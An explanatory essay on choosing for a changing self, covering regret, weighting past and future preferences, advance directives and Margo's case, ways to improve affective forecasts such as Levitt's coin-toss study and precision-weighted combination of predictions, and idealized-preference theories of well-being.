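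Parents' answers about whether they regret having children are hard to interpret. Someone who loves their child may be unable to wish that the child did not exist, even if they would have been better off childless. Parents may also be ashamed to admit regret, and because they cannot undo the decision, they have a reason to look for the good in it. Paul cites sociological evidence that having a child can lead people to value being a parent. So if few parents report regret, most may have chosen well, or having a child may have changed what they wanted.

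A parent who reports regret has usually had to overcome these pressures, so their answer is stronger evidence than a contented parent's. The regret may still come from a lack of money or help rather than a dislike of being a parent. Regretful parents are also more likely to volunteer for a study of regret, so such a study cannot show how common regret is. Sally would learn most from parents who were once as eager as she is, and Anne from parents who were once as reluctant as she is, if someone recorded those feelings before the child was born.

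## Choosing between a person's earlier and later preferences

Suppose Anne finds a study of that kind in which nearly all the mothers who were once as reluctant as she is are now glad they had a child. That may not settle whether she should have one. She would be glad partly because having a child had changed what she wanted, and if she stays childless, she may be just as glad that she did.

*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses the same difficulty in public policy. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that whether a government may nudge people towards an option depends on how those people would judge the nudge themselves. But the nudge may have produced that judgement. Even if Anne's prediction were perfectly accurate, she would still have to decide which of her preferences to go by.

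### When being glad afterwards is a good reason

People often choose by asking whether they will be glad afterwards. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives the example of spending an evening working on a paper instead of going to the cinema. Someone who expects to be glad tomorrow that they worked has a good reason to work. But if a fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of having a baby, most people would say she should wait, even if she knows that she would love the child and be glad she had it.

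Harman thinks a mother can reasonably admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited and still not wish that she had, because then this child would not exist. But it is a mistake to infer that the girl should therefore prefer not to wait. That inference assumes a principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires: if a person reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and expects to be in no worse position to judge, she should have that preference now. Harman rejects the principle because what people can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom they love, and the girl does not yet have a child to love.

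Being glad afterwards is only evidence that an option was better, and sometimes poor evidence. Someone who finishes a paper instead of seeing a film will be glad because finishing the paper is worth more. But a mother who had a baby at fourteen would be glad she did whether or not it was wise, so her gladness is poor evidence that it was. Harman adds that the evidence is also poor if the person would be glad only because they had been misled or could no longer identify with the person they would otherwise have become.

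How strongly someone would feel afterward does not show which choice is better either. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely coping and knows that a fifth child would make the whole family worse off. She would be glad of either choice, but more intensely so if she had the child, because love for a child is a stronger feeling than satisfaction with a prudent decision.

Harman applies the argument to parents who decide against a cochlear implant for a deaf baby because they expect to be glad later that they did. The parents of a deaf adult can reasonably be glad that their child is who he is, but Harman thinks this does not show that they were right to refuse the implant. Harman also assumes that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which many deaf people dispute. The case of the fourteen-year-old does not depend on that assumption.

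An assessor can ask exactly what the person expects to be glad about. A patient who expects to be glad of surgery because it makes the cancer less likely to return can already recognize that advantage. Anne might want the close relationship that parents have with their children, and that could be a reason to have a child, but the fact that she would be unable to wish her own child away is not a reason to have one.

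### Present preferences and past ones

The simplest rule is that a person should go by the preferences they have when they choose. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes a case that makes this hard to accept. Erik's pension scheme offers him a free trip to a theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. He would love the rides now but probably won't at ninety. If only his present taste for rides counted, he should pay. A defender of the rule can reply that Erik also wants, now, to enjoy himself when he is old. Most people want that, but the rule would still allow someone who doesn't to ignore what they will want later.

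One could instead count a person's preferences at all times equally, but then past preferences count too. Derek Parfit raised this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). When he was young, he wanted above all to be a poet, whether or not he would go on wanting it, but he later lost the desire. If all times count equally, a strong desire that lasted for years could give him a reason to write poems he no longer wanted to write. Richard Hare raised the same problem with his boyhood ambition to drive trains. Richard Brandt concluded that what someone wanted ten years ago should have no influence on what they do for themselves now.

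Pettigrew thinks Brandt goes too far. Suppose Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician, giving up time with friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to study physics. Her years of schoolwork earned her a university place, so she is benefiting from sacrifices her earlier self made for a different purpose. Pettigrew compares her to a young woman whose late grandmother gave up a lot for her education and hoped she would go to university. The granddaughter may reasonably give some weight to that hope, and Pettigrew thinks Blandine may likewise give some weight to her earlier self's wish to be a musician.

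The two cases differ because Blandine changed her mind and the grandmother never did. Pettigrew replies that we should think of a person as something like a company whose members are their selves at different times. On this view, Blandine's earlier selves never gave up music, and a later self replaced them. Readers who think of Blandine as one person who changed her mind will find the comparison less convincing.

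A person's latest preference may also fail to reflect their values. Parfit and James Griffin imagined a lifelong atheist who becomes terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Many people feel that he should not send for one, which suggests that his past values still count. Pettigrew suspects that the man's values have not changed and that fear is tempting him to act against them. He would take a different view of an atheist who converted after days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and was then fatally injured on her way home, because her wish for a priest would express what she now believed. When a person's preference changes suddenly, an assessor has to judge whether their values have changed or only their state of mind.

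### The pill that replaces a person's attachments

Future preferences raise a different problem, because a person's choice can determine what they will later want. The essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Arneson. A man loves his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and his life is going very well. A pill would make him stop caring about all of them and want only to read about science. He would leave his family, live modestly and be even more satisfied than he is now, without being deceived about anything.

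If a better life is just a more satisfied one, he should take the pill. John Rawls objected that people who reasoned this way would be "bare persons", ready to drop any loyalty for the sake of greater overall satisfaction. Parfit makes a similar point with the example of an addictive drug. The addict wakes every morning with a very strong desire for an injection and always has a supply. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. If well-being were the sum of a person's satisfied desires, getting someone addicted to this drug would make them better off.

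One response is to count only preferences that the person will have whichever option they take. Under this rule, Erik's preferences at ninety count, because he will lose his taste for theme parks whether or not he pays the £50. The man with the pill will come to care only about science if he takes it, so that preference does not count. If he refuses the pill, he neglects nobody, because the self who would have wanted it never exists. His present attachments count because he already has them.

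The same reasoning would block some changes that seem good for people. The girl whose family steers her towards keeping house might come to love science, but only if she studied it, so her future love of it would not count unless she already wanted to learn. The essay considers a compromise in which new preferences also count, but can justify giving up old ones only if they bring a large gain. It concludes that even this imposes too much on people who do not want to change.

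### How people feel about the life they are leading

In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Krister Bykvist considers someone who is wondering whether to marry. If they marry, they will prefer being single, and if they stay single, they will prefer being married. A rule that counts only the preferences they would have whichever option they took cannot use either of these. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007), Bykvist explains that marrying would raise their standards for marriage, and their own marriage would fall short of them.

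Bykvist also shows that the rule can go wrong when a preference does hold either way. In this example, a positive number means that the person favours a life, a negative number that they dislike it, and zero that they do not care:

| | Attitude to life A | Attitude to life B |
|---|---|---|
| If they lead life A | 0 | −2 |
| If they lead life B | 8 | 6 |

They prefer A to B by two points whichever life they lead, so the rule makes A better for them. But they would be indifferent to A while leading it and would favour B while leading it. If a life is good for someone exactly when they favour it while leading it, then B is good for them and A is not. A therefore cannot be the better life, which contradicts the rule.

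Bykvist rejects the principle about preferences held either way. On his account, how good a life is for someone depends on how they feel about it while leading it, not on how they would feel about it without leading it.

An example of Pettigrew's makes this easier to accept. One menu offers a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, followed by lemon sorbet. The other offers a pill that makes you hate lemon sorbet, and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less, followed by chocolate ice cream. Either pill leaves you preferring chocolate, so you will wish you had been given chocolate on the first menu and be glad you were on the second. The first menu is still obviously better, because you will love what you eat.

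The example also explains why Pettigrew is more critical than Harman of the thought "I'll be glad I did it". When you are glad of a choice, you prefer the life you have to the one you turned down, judging both by your new tastes. Pettigrew thinks you should instead compare how much you would value each life while living it. So even someone who expects to be glad they went for a run has to ask whether they would have valued watching a film more, had they done that instead.

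Taken alone, though, Bykvist's principle seems to favour the pill that replaces a man's attachments, since he would be more satisfied with his life of reading while leading it. His present love for his family would count only towards the life in which he kept them.

Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, makes a related objection to Bykvist's account of how well a life is going at different times. A young person may love adventure and dislike quiet, then reverse both preferences in old age. Bykvist would judge their youth by the young self's attitudes and their old age by the old self's. Moreno thinks this seems right only because we imagine preferences such as a taste for grapes. A young person who likes grapes does not usually care whether they will eat any at eighty. But people care about some parts of their future, such as whether they will still be honest, and Moreno sees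 no good reason to ignore those attitudes just because the person holds them at a different time.

### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew's own proposal is to give some weight to the values of each self and choose the option with the highest weighted average. Suppose someone is deciding whether to emigrate. At present they value staying at 60 out of 100 and going at 30. If they stay, their values will not change, so their later self will also value staying at 60. If they go, they will come to value the new life at 80. Let w be the weight of the present self and 1 − w the weight of the later self, and leave past selves out:

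value of staying = 60w + 60(1 − w) = 60

value of going = 30w + 80(1 − w) = 80 − 50w

Going is better when 80 − 50w is more than 60, which is when w is below 0.4. Someone who gives their present self half the weight should stay, even though they would be happier with life abroad than they are with life at home.

Whether a person should follow her present or later preferences depends on how much weight each self gets and how much each stands to gain or lose. In Pettigrew's main example, Aneri must choose between police work and conservation work. She now values the conservation job at 5 and police work at 3, but police training tends to make people value conformity more, and as an officer she would value police work at 10. She should join the police if her present self gets less than 5/7 (about 0.71) of the total weight.

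The result is different for the pill. Suppose the man values his present life at 90 and the life of reading at 10, but would value the life of reading at 95 after taking the pill. He should take it only if his present preferences get a weight below about 0.06. A person whose life is already going very well has little to gain from new preferences, so giving even a small weight to his present ones is enough to favor keeping them. This explains why the pill seems a bad idea even if the later self's satisfaction matters.

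### What could fix the weights

An impartial person might give every moment of their life the same weight. For a young adult choosing a career, the present would then count for almost nothing beside the decades ahead. Pettigrew objects that equal weighting would make it too easy to abandon one's values. Suppose an activist can make their society somewhat less oppressive, and values the improved society at 5 in the past, present and future. If they do nothing, they will gradually come to approve of the oppression. They value the unchanged society at 3 in the past and present, but would value it at 10 in the future. With equal weights, doing nothing averages 5.3 and activism averages 5, so the activist should do nothing and learn to like the oppression. Excluding values that nobody should have would help, but people also "sell out" by adopting values that are not monstrous, and equal weights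 would still favor many of those changes.

Pettigrew follows Parfit in suggesting that we may care more about selves with whom we have a closer connection. Two selves are closer if one made sacrifices that benefit the other, if they share more memories and beliefs, or if they value similar things. Similarity of values favours the activist's present self over the one who would approve of oppression.

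Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman supports the idea. As a young socialist, the nobleman signs a document that will give the land he inherits to the peasants. Only his wife can cancel it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse, because the older man is in an important sense not the person to whom she made the promise.

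Giving more weight to selves with similar values means that the more a later self disagrees with the present one, the less its preferences count. Pettigrew sees this as an advantage, because otherwise a future self could override the present one simply by wanting something intensely enough. But the same rule gives someone with bad values an excuse to ignore the better person they could become. Pettigrew allows that rational people can set their weights in many different ways, so two people with identical values and forecasts could reasonably make opposite choices. An assessor can work out which weights would favour each option and ask the person whether they accept them, but cannot calculate the correct weights.

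### Whether two selves' values fit on one scale

The calculation also assumes that the later self's rating of 80 is equivalent to a rating of 80 today. Suppose the emigrant would rate the new life 80 only because they had started giving higher ratings, and it would be worth 65 on the scale they use today. Going would then be better only if w was below 1/7, or about 0.14, instead of below 0.4.

The gambles that economists use to measure values do not solve this, because they show only where an outcome lies between a person's own best and worst outcomes. Setting everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1 does not solve it either. Pettigrew imagines a man who keeps thinking up more horrible tortures. Each new torture becomes his worst outcome and raises the value of everything else, including a lemon ice cream, although he likes ice cream no more than before.

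Another idea is to find something whose value has not changed. Aneri might say that she likes chocolate and vanilla ice cream exactly as much as she did before she joined the police. But only the difference that the flavour makes to her day has stayed the same. The total value of a day with chocolate ice cream has gone up, because she now spends it as a contented police officer. Pettigrew therefore has her compare changes in value with differences in value. For instance, she might judge that the value she puts on a particular life as an officer has risen by as much as having chocolate instead of vanilla would add to it. Two comparisons of this kind are enough to put both selves on the same scale.

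Pettigrew thinks people can reasonably make such judgements. But they are hard to make when they matter, because Aneri has to decide before she joins, when she can only predict how her values will change. Even afterwards she would have to remember how much she used to value things, and people who have had a colostomy reversed seem to misremember how the colostomy affected them. A choice that depends on whether w is 0.35 or 0.45 is probably too close for this method to settle. The method is more useful when one option comes out best on every weight and scale that the person finds believable.

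### Advance directives and the contented patient

An advance directive is a document in which people set out what medical treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Without one, relatives often have to guess. A directive binds a person's later self much as the nobleman's document does, except that the later self may be unable to understand it.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a real patient, Margo, in *Life's Dominion* (1993). She had Alzheimer's disease and seemed very happy. She enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches and liked to read mysteries, even though she kept losing her place. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if she had signed a directive years earlier refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness once she had dementia. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

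Dworkin argued that the directive should prevail. He held that people have experiential interests in enjoying what they do and critical interests in living the kind of life they think good. Margo can still enjoy herself, but she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole. For Dworkin, the right to autonomy protects people's ability to shape their lives according to their own values. Margo could change her mind if she still had that ability, but she has lost it, so the last decisions she made while competent keep their authority.

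The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should care for patients as they are now. People who write directives may know little about dementia and wrongly expect it to be miserable, and they cannot revise their instructions once they find out what it is like. Dresser also doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin thought about giving their lives an overall shape, since many take life one day at a time. It also seems cruel to let a contented woman die for the sake of values she no longer understands.

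Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that Dworkin was wrong about when a patient's present values deserve respect. In her view, some patients with Alzheimer's disease can no longer see their lives as a whole but still value things, such as being useful to other people, rather than just wanting them. If so, others should respect these patients' present values as well as attend to their comfort.

In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Parfit argued that a person's past commitments may bind them less when the psychological connection between their earlier and later selves is weak. Severe dementia greatly weakens this connection, which seems to support Dresser's view. Pettigrew's weights are less decisive because they depend on who is choosing. When the competent Margo writes her directive, her later self is distant and might get little weight, but from the perspective of Margo as she is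 now, the earlier self is the distant one. A doctor has no obvious reason to start from one self rather than the other.

Bykvist's principle favours the later Margo, since she likes the life she is leading. But it leaves out a concern that Moreno's distinction identifies. A woman who dreads living with dementia cares about what will happen to her then, much as someone might care about dying with dignity, as well as thinking that she would hate it if she had it today. There may also be only one considered preference in this dispute, since the earlier Margo had a view about how her life should end, while the later Margo enjoys her days and may have no view about that.

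The reason behind the directive therefore matters. If Margo refused treatment because she expected to be miserable, her forecast was wrong, and Dresser has the better case. If she knew that she might be happy and refused anyway, because she did not want her life to end that way, her happiness does not show that she made a mistake. Someone helping to write a directive could ask, "Would you still want this if you were content?" and record the answer. This would make clear whether the refusal rested on a mistaken forecast, though it would not remove the objection that doctors owe something to the contented patient.

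### How stable treatment preferences are

A directive is also less convincing if its author might have written something different a year later. In *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, Auriemma, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) reviewed studies that asked the same people more than once about treatment at the end of life. Of the 24 studies with enough data to calculate how many preferences stayed the same, 17 found that more than 70 per cent did.

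Preferences were more stable among hospital patients and seriously ill outpatients than among older people without a serious illness. They were also more stable among people who had already taken part in planning their future care. Refusals of treatment tended to be more stable than requests for it. The reviewers found no consistent link between changes in health and changes in preference in the nine studies that looked at this.

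A figure of 70 per cent is only weak evidence of settled preferences. It is not clear evidence of changing values either, because people with a fixed preference who make a mistake nearly one time in five would produce about the same figure.

Some preference changes are temporary. In *Context Changes Choices*, Ditto and colleagues (2006) found that older adults wanted less life-sustaining treatment soon after a hospital stay than they had before it. Several months later, their preferences had nearly returned to their original level. This could be projection bias, if people still felt weak when they answered. Patients may also have learned something in hospital about what treatment involves and then gradually forgotten it. In either case, a directive signed during a hospital stay should be reviewed with the patient a few months later, while they can still change it.

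## Improving the prediction before the choice is made

If Margo refused treatment because she expected to be miserable with dementia, someone could have tested that expectation before she signed. A person can take several steps to improve a forecast before choosing, and the first is to write it down. They can then see how much each later step changes it, and they cannot misremember it afterwards.

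### Asking people who live with the outcome

The next step is to ask people who already have the outcome how they feel. Someone living with a stoma bases their answer on days that also include meals, work and their own ways of coping, which people tend to leave out when they first imagine life with a stoma.

In *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009), undergraduate women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a male student. Some saw his photograph and a short profile that included details such as his age, height and favourite film. Others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of her own date with him. Those who saw only the rating made more accurate predictions. The sample was 25 women according to the published abstract, but 33 according to Time. A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted their reactions to a peer's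 evaluation, had a similar result. The improvement was 30 to 60 per cent, according to Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010).

The speed-dating sample was small, and a list of favourites is a poor basis for predicting how a conversation will go. A woman who saw a rating of 70 may also have predicted better because she learned roughly how students rate five minutes of chat. That would improve her absolute accuracy even if she learned nothing about this particular man.

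The method also depends on people having similar tastes. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* quotes Gilbert's argument that they do, because nearly everyone prefers warmth to cold and friends to enemies, and people tend to live among others like themselves. The argument applies less well to life with a stoma, because patients differ in their complications, jobs and partners' reactions.

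People are reluctant to use such reports. Both participants and independent judges in the experiments thought information about the event would produce better predictions than another person's reaction to it. A patient may likewise pay more attention to a leaflet about stoma bags than to how satisfied other patients are.

Other people's reports can correct large mistakes about how illness would feel. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, sampled the moods of dialysis patients and healthy people over a week. According to Coleman, the patients averaged 0.7 on a scale from −2 to +2, and the healthy people averaged 0.8. Healthy people predicted that they would average −0.4 on dialysis, so the patients' average would have been a much better guide.

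But the patients were also mistaken in thinking they would average 1.2 if they were healthy, well above what healthy people reported. Memory can distort the comparison in the same direction. Coleman describes kidney transplant patients who expected their quality of life to rise by about 25 points out of 100 but reported a rise of 15. Afterwards they remembered their lives before the transplant as much worse than they had rated them at the time. Asking patients how they feel now is therefore safer than asking how much better or worse off another outcome would make them.

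Patients might also say they are happier than they are. Loewenstein and Ubel tested this by telephoning people with Parkinson's disease. Half heard that the call came from the clinic that treated them, and half heard only that university researchers were surveying people in the area. Both groups reported the same average life satisfaction. In another study, people with diabetes or emphysema and people without these illnesses rated the illness along with 26 other circumstances, such as dandruff, a long commute and quadriplegia. If the patients had tended to give higher ratings in general, they would have rated the other circumstances higher too, but they did not.

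Neither check prevents bias in who gets asked. Patients who volunteer to talk to newcomers may be those who have coped best, so someone considering a stoma should also ask the clinic to find a patient who has had a hard time.

### Listing what else will fill the days

A person can then list what they will be doing on an ordinary day after the outcome. This is a remedy for focalism, and Wilson and Gilbert think it works "to some degree". Football fans who tried it made milder forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that these were more accurate. Some people may already think this way. Coleman cites a study in Canada in which students of European descent overestimated how strongly they would feel but Asian students did not, apparently because the Asian students thought more about the wider context.

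The method can backfire when the outcome would spoil the listed activities. This may have happened in *Disability and Sunshine* (Ubel, Jepson and Loewenstein, 2005), where healthy people did attention exercises. A list of ordinary days also leaves out days that remind people of the event. In a study that Coleman describes, people overestimated how bad they would feel after a break-up but underestimated how bad they would feel about it on Valentine's Day. A patient considering a stoma should therefore list a normal Tuesday and also a long flight or a first night with a new partner.

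### Thinking through past adaptation

Listing other activities does not help people foresee that they will adapt. Wilson and Gilbert think people overlook how readily they make sense of new events. On their account, people attend to an event they do not understand, react to it, explain it to themselves and then adapt.

One exercise meant to improve people's predictions asks them to recall how their feelings about past events faded. In a study by Ubel and colleagues, it raised healthy people's ratings of life with a disability, but the study did not follow anyone into a disability to see whether the new predictions were right. Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2008), in *Considering adaptation in preference elicitations*, randomly assigned people to do the exercise or not and found that it had no significant effect on how much they would sacrifice to avoid a health condition.

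The exercise could make a forecast worse if the person already expects to adapt. Peeters, Smith and colleagues found in two studies that people with new disabilities expected their well-being to improve significantly but later reported little improvement. Odermatt and Stutzer found that disabled people in Germany were instead somewhat too pessimistic, though that result was uncertain. Raising every forecast about disability by a fixed amount would therefore be a mistake.

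People can also be wrong about which conditions they would adapt to. Coleman cites research in which people wrongly expected to adapt better to depression than to paraplegia. Someone who once got over losing a job has learned little about whether they would get used to constant pain. A better comparison is a past problem that took up their attention about as often as the new one would.

### Short trials and waiting periods

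Some outcomes can be tried out before the choice is made, although others, such as donating a kidney, cannot. A patient could wear a stoma bag partly filled with water for a weekend, and a couple thinking of moving to the country could rent there for a month in winter. A trial lets people rely less on imagination, but they experience only the beginning. The patient would notice the bag far more than someone who had worn one for years, and the couple might enjoy a novelty that would wear off. Both the patient and the couple would also know that they could stop. A trial is therefore better at answering a narrow question, such as whether the bag shows under work clothes, than at showing what life would be like in five years.

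Waiting helps when a forecast depends on a temporary state, such as pain or shock, because the person can forecast again a few weeks later and compare the two forecasts. But waiting can do harm, for example if a tumour grows in the meantime. A long waiting period may also favour the status quo even when a change would be better, because people keep their current arrangements while they wait.

### A coin toss for major decisions

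In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Steven Levitt (2020) found some evidence that people do stay put too often. In 2013, he set up a website for people who were struggling with a decision. Visitors chose a question, such as whether to leave a job, and the site tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making the change within two months, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least that long. There were 22,511 usable tosses. Levitt surveyed people two and six months later, and some also named a friend or relative for him to survey.

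Many people ignored the coin, but it had some influence even on important decisions, such as ending a relationship or going back to study. Six months later, people who got heads were about 11 percentage points more likely to have made the change. Those who had changed were about 1 point happier on a scale from 1 to 10 than those who had not. This is only a correlation, and people who leave their jobs may differ in many ways from people who stay.

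The coin allows a better comparison, because chance alone decided who got heads. Levitt estimated the effect of changing by dividing the difference in happiness by the difference in behaviour:

effect of changing = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) / (share changing after heads − share changing after tails)

The published estimate of 2.15 points implies that people who got heads were about 0.24 points happier than people who got tails (0.241 / 0.112 = 2.15). All of that small difference counts as the result of the extra changes, so the calculation is valid only if the coin affected happiness in no other way. These are the results at six months, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors:

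| Decision | Changers compared with others | Estimated effect of changing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All important decisions | 1.01 | 2.15 | 0.88 to 3.43 |
| Less important decisions | 0.19 | −0.08 | −0.46 to 0.30 |
| Leaving a job | 1.89 | 5.20 | 0.67 to 9.74 |
| Ending a relationship | 0.28 | 2.70 | 0.23 to 5.17 |
| Having a child | 0.40 | −0.45 | −2.97 to 2.07 |

The estimates for single decisions are too imprecise to be much use. For example, an effect of 9.74 points is impossible on a scale from 1 to 10. The estimate for having a child is also almost no evidence about the effects of parenthood, because anyone who started trying after the toss could not have had a baby six months later.

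The estimate applies only to people so undecided that a coin toss could change their choice, so it doesn't show that divorce would make a happily married person happier. The participants were also unusual in that most came to the study through publicity connected with Levitt's *Freakonomics* books and podcast, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated.

Drop-out is harder to judge. Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys at two months but only 8,159 at six, partly because the study ended before some people were due for the second one. He used the friends' reports to check who had stopped replying. For important decisions, people who had followed the coin were about 7 percentage points more likely to complete the six-month survey than those who had not. He calculated that this difference might account for 25 to 30 per cent of the coin's apparent influence on behaviour.

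The estimate for happiness would be badly wrong if happy people were especially likely to reply after heads and unhappy people after tails. Levitt found no sign of this, but the six-month check compared groups of only about 100 to 150 people, so it could have missed a moderate bias.

At two months, the estimated effect on happiness was only 0.55 points and not statistically significant. Yet people who had made a change because of the coin toss were already much more likely to say they had decided correctly. They may have been right, or they may have come to approve of the change because they had made it. The later gain in happiness is better evidence than their early approval that the change was good for them.

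For someone who has gone back and forth for months about leaving a job, the study gives some reason to lean towards leaving. It gives no such guidance to a patient with rectal cancer, because that patient cannot choose to carry on as before.

### Using regret rates for irreversible choices

When a choice is final, people often ask how many others regret it. Suppose a hospital writes to 1,000 people who have donated a kidney. Of these, 600 reply, and 30 say they regret it. (All the figures in this part are invented.) The regret rate among those who replied is 5 per cent. Among all 1,000 donors, it could be anything from 3 per cent, if none of the silent donors regret it, to 43 per cent, if all of them do. If the silent donors are three times as likely to regret it as those who replied, the overall rate is:

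(30 + 0.15 × 400) / 1,000 = 9 per cent

Kidney donors may be less willing to reply to a survey if their own health has suffered or the recipient's body has rejected the kidney. A prospective donor should therefore find out how many people replied before giving much weight to the rate the survey reports.

Rationalization can also make the rate of reported regret too low among donors, as it can among parents. A woman who gave a kidney to her brother may feel that admitting regret would mean wishing he were still ill. It helps to ask donors about things that are harder to explain away, such as lasting pain, lost earnings or quarrels with the recipient.

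Hospitals screen donors and turn some away, so the rate covers only people who passed. Someone with a borderline test result, or under family pressure to donate, cannot assume it applies to them.

For sterilization, age and time since the operation matter more, because people's wishes about children can change when they meet a new partner. A woman of 25 needs the rate of regret among women who had the operation at about her age, ideally measured 15 years later. A survey of mothers in their late thirties, taken a year after the operation, would probably underestimate her chance of regret. The wording of the survey question also matters, since a woman may wish she could have another child and still think she decided well.

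A woman considering sterilisation also needs to know how often women regret deciding against it. If 10 per cent of women who have the operation regret it, but 20 per cent of similar women who decide against it regret that, the difference is a reason to have the operation rather than wait. She would also have to consider how bad each kind of regret is, because a longing for a child may be much worse than years of annoyance with contraception.

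### Combining one's own forecast with other people's reports

After these steps, a person may still have two conflicting predictions. Suppose a patient predicts that they would rate life with a stoma 30 out of 100, while similar patients who have a stoma rate it 65 on average. The patient can combine the two by giving more weight to whichever is usually more accurate.

Accuracy here means a low error variance, the average squared error. Suppose it is 400 for the patient's own forecast and 225 for the other patients' average, so the typical errors are about 20 and 15 points. The 225 has to include how much patients differ from one another, because a survey of thousands could measure the average almost perfectly and still be 15 points off for this patient.

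Each prediction gets a weight in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by its error variance:

weight on own forecast = (1/400) / (1/400 + 1/225) = 0.36

combined forecast = 0.36 × 30 + 0.64 × 65 = 52.4

The error variance of the combined forecast is 1 / (1/400 + 1/225) = 144, which means a typical error of 12 points. This is smaller than the error of either prediction alone, but still large. If the alternative treatment would certainly rate 50, and errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that life with the stoma would rate higher is only about 58 per cent. The combined forecast therefore makes the choice close, although the patient's own forecast had made the stoma look clearly worse.

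The patient's own view still counts for about a third, which may partly answer Paul's worry that choosing by statistics alienates people from their decisions. But the method makes three assumptions:

- **Neither prediction is biased.** If people who have never had a stoma typically predict 20 points too low, the patient should first raise 30 to 50. The combined forecast is then about 60.
- **The errors are independent.** An unexpected complication would make both predictions too high. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the patient's own forecast should get a weight of only 0.23, and the combined forecast is about 57. Its typical error is then 14.4 points, hardly better than the other patients' average alone. Errors also become less independent if the patient hears the average before making a forecast, which is another reason to write the forecast down first.
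- **The other patients are comparable.** If most of them are retired, their average may be a poor guide for someone who works on building sites.

The variances are also hard to estimate in practice. To estimate the variance of 400, a clinic would need records of what earlier patients predicted before surgery and how they rated their lives afterwards. Without such records, the patient can try several plausible weights and see whether the better option changes.

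The other patients' ratings may not match how they feel. If they rate their lives 10 points higher than they feel, because they use the scale differently or want to seem cheerful, the patient should lower 65 to 55, which brings the combined forecast down to 46. If nobody knows whether the ratings are too high or too low, but they could easily be 15 points out, the error variance rises from 225 to 450. The patient's own forecast then gets slightly more than half the weight, and the combined forecast is again about 46. Either correction would make the alternative treatment, at 50, look better than the stoma.

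No such correction is available if the other patients really are content, but only because they have stopped wanting what they cannot have. In that case, 65 may accurately predict how this patient would come to rate life with a stoma. Changing the variance cannot settle whether that contentment is a good reason to choose the stoma, because that is a question about value.

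## What idealized reflection can and cannot correct

Some philosophers would answer that question by asking for the patient's idealized preference, which is what the patient would want with fuller information and better reasoning. On their view, things are good for people because people want them, but only idealized wants count. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, explains why actual wants are not enough. A woman may long to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are badly matched, and the marriage may not benefit her. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no wish to try it and still benefit from eating it.

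### Informed choosers and informed advisers

Richard Brandt described one way to idealize a preference in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). The person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly and vividly, at times when those facts could influence what they want. A desire is rational if it would survive this process, which Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy. A patient might dread a stoma because they remember a grandparent whose bag often leaked. If thinking repeatedly about how well modern bags work would make the dread fade, Brandt would not count it as rational.

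But thinking about facts can change a desire without correcting it. A patient who keeps picturing the surgeon's incision might come to dread an operation they had sensibly accepted, without learning anything new. Brandt's test would then count against the sensible preference.

Peter Railton proposed a different version in 1986, based on what a fully informed person would want their actual, uninformed self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. The change matters because the two selves have different needs. A fully informed person has no use for a second medical opinion, but would want their actual self to get one. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*,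 notes that even leading critics consider Railton's version an improvement.

Both versions seem to remove forecasting errors by definition. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already required the chooser to have "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting the option would be like. A patient with such a forecast would know how often they would think about the stoma and how much they would adapt to it. But these theories are based on what the patient would want rather than how they would feel, so a patient who correctly foresaw a near-normal mood could still have an idealized preference for avoiding the stoma.

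### Whether one person could compare every life

A perfect forecast may be impossible, as Sobel argued in 1994 and Connie Rosati in 1995. In one of Sobel's examples, someone who has kissed many people can no longer find out what it would have been like if a different one of them had been their first kiss. Similarly, a person who tried every possible life in turn would remember the earlier ones, and those memories would change what the later lives were like.

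Even if we could erase the person's memory after each life and restore all the memories at the end, the person would have to compare the lives using whatever tastes they had at that point. Rosati emphasized a similar difficulty with personality. A restless person and a placid one would experience life in a monastery differently, and nobody can be both restless and placid while comparing the two experiences. Even someone who has lived both ways may compare them unfairly. For example, former colostomy patients may misremember life with the colostomy or judge it by their present tastes.

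This objection seems decisive against any theory that requires knowledge of every possible life. It is weaker when someone is comparing only two treatments, because they need to know only enough to rank them. In 2009, Sobel still considered informed-desire theories the most plausible available, although he did not claim to have answered every objection to them.

### The order in which people learn things

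Two people can learn the same facts and end up wanting different things because they learned them in a different order. Suppose a young man reads a persuasive book defending selfishness and then spends a year caring for his dying father. He might resent the year and become more selfish. If he had cared for his father first, he might have found the book shallow.

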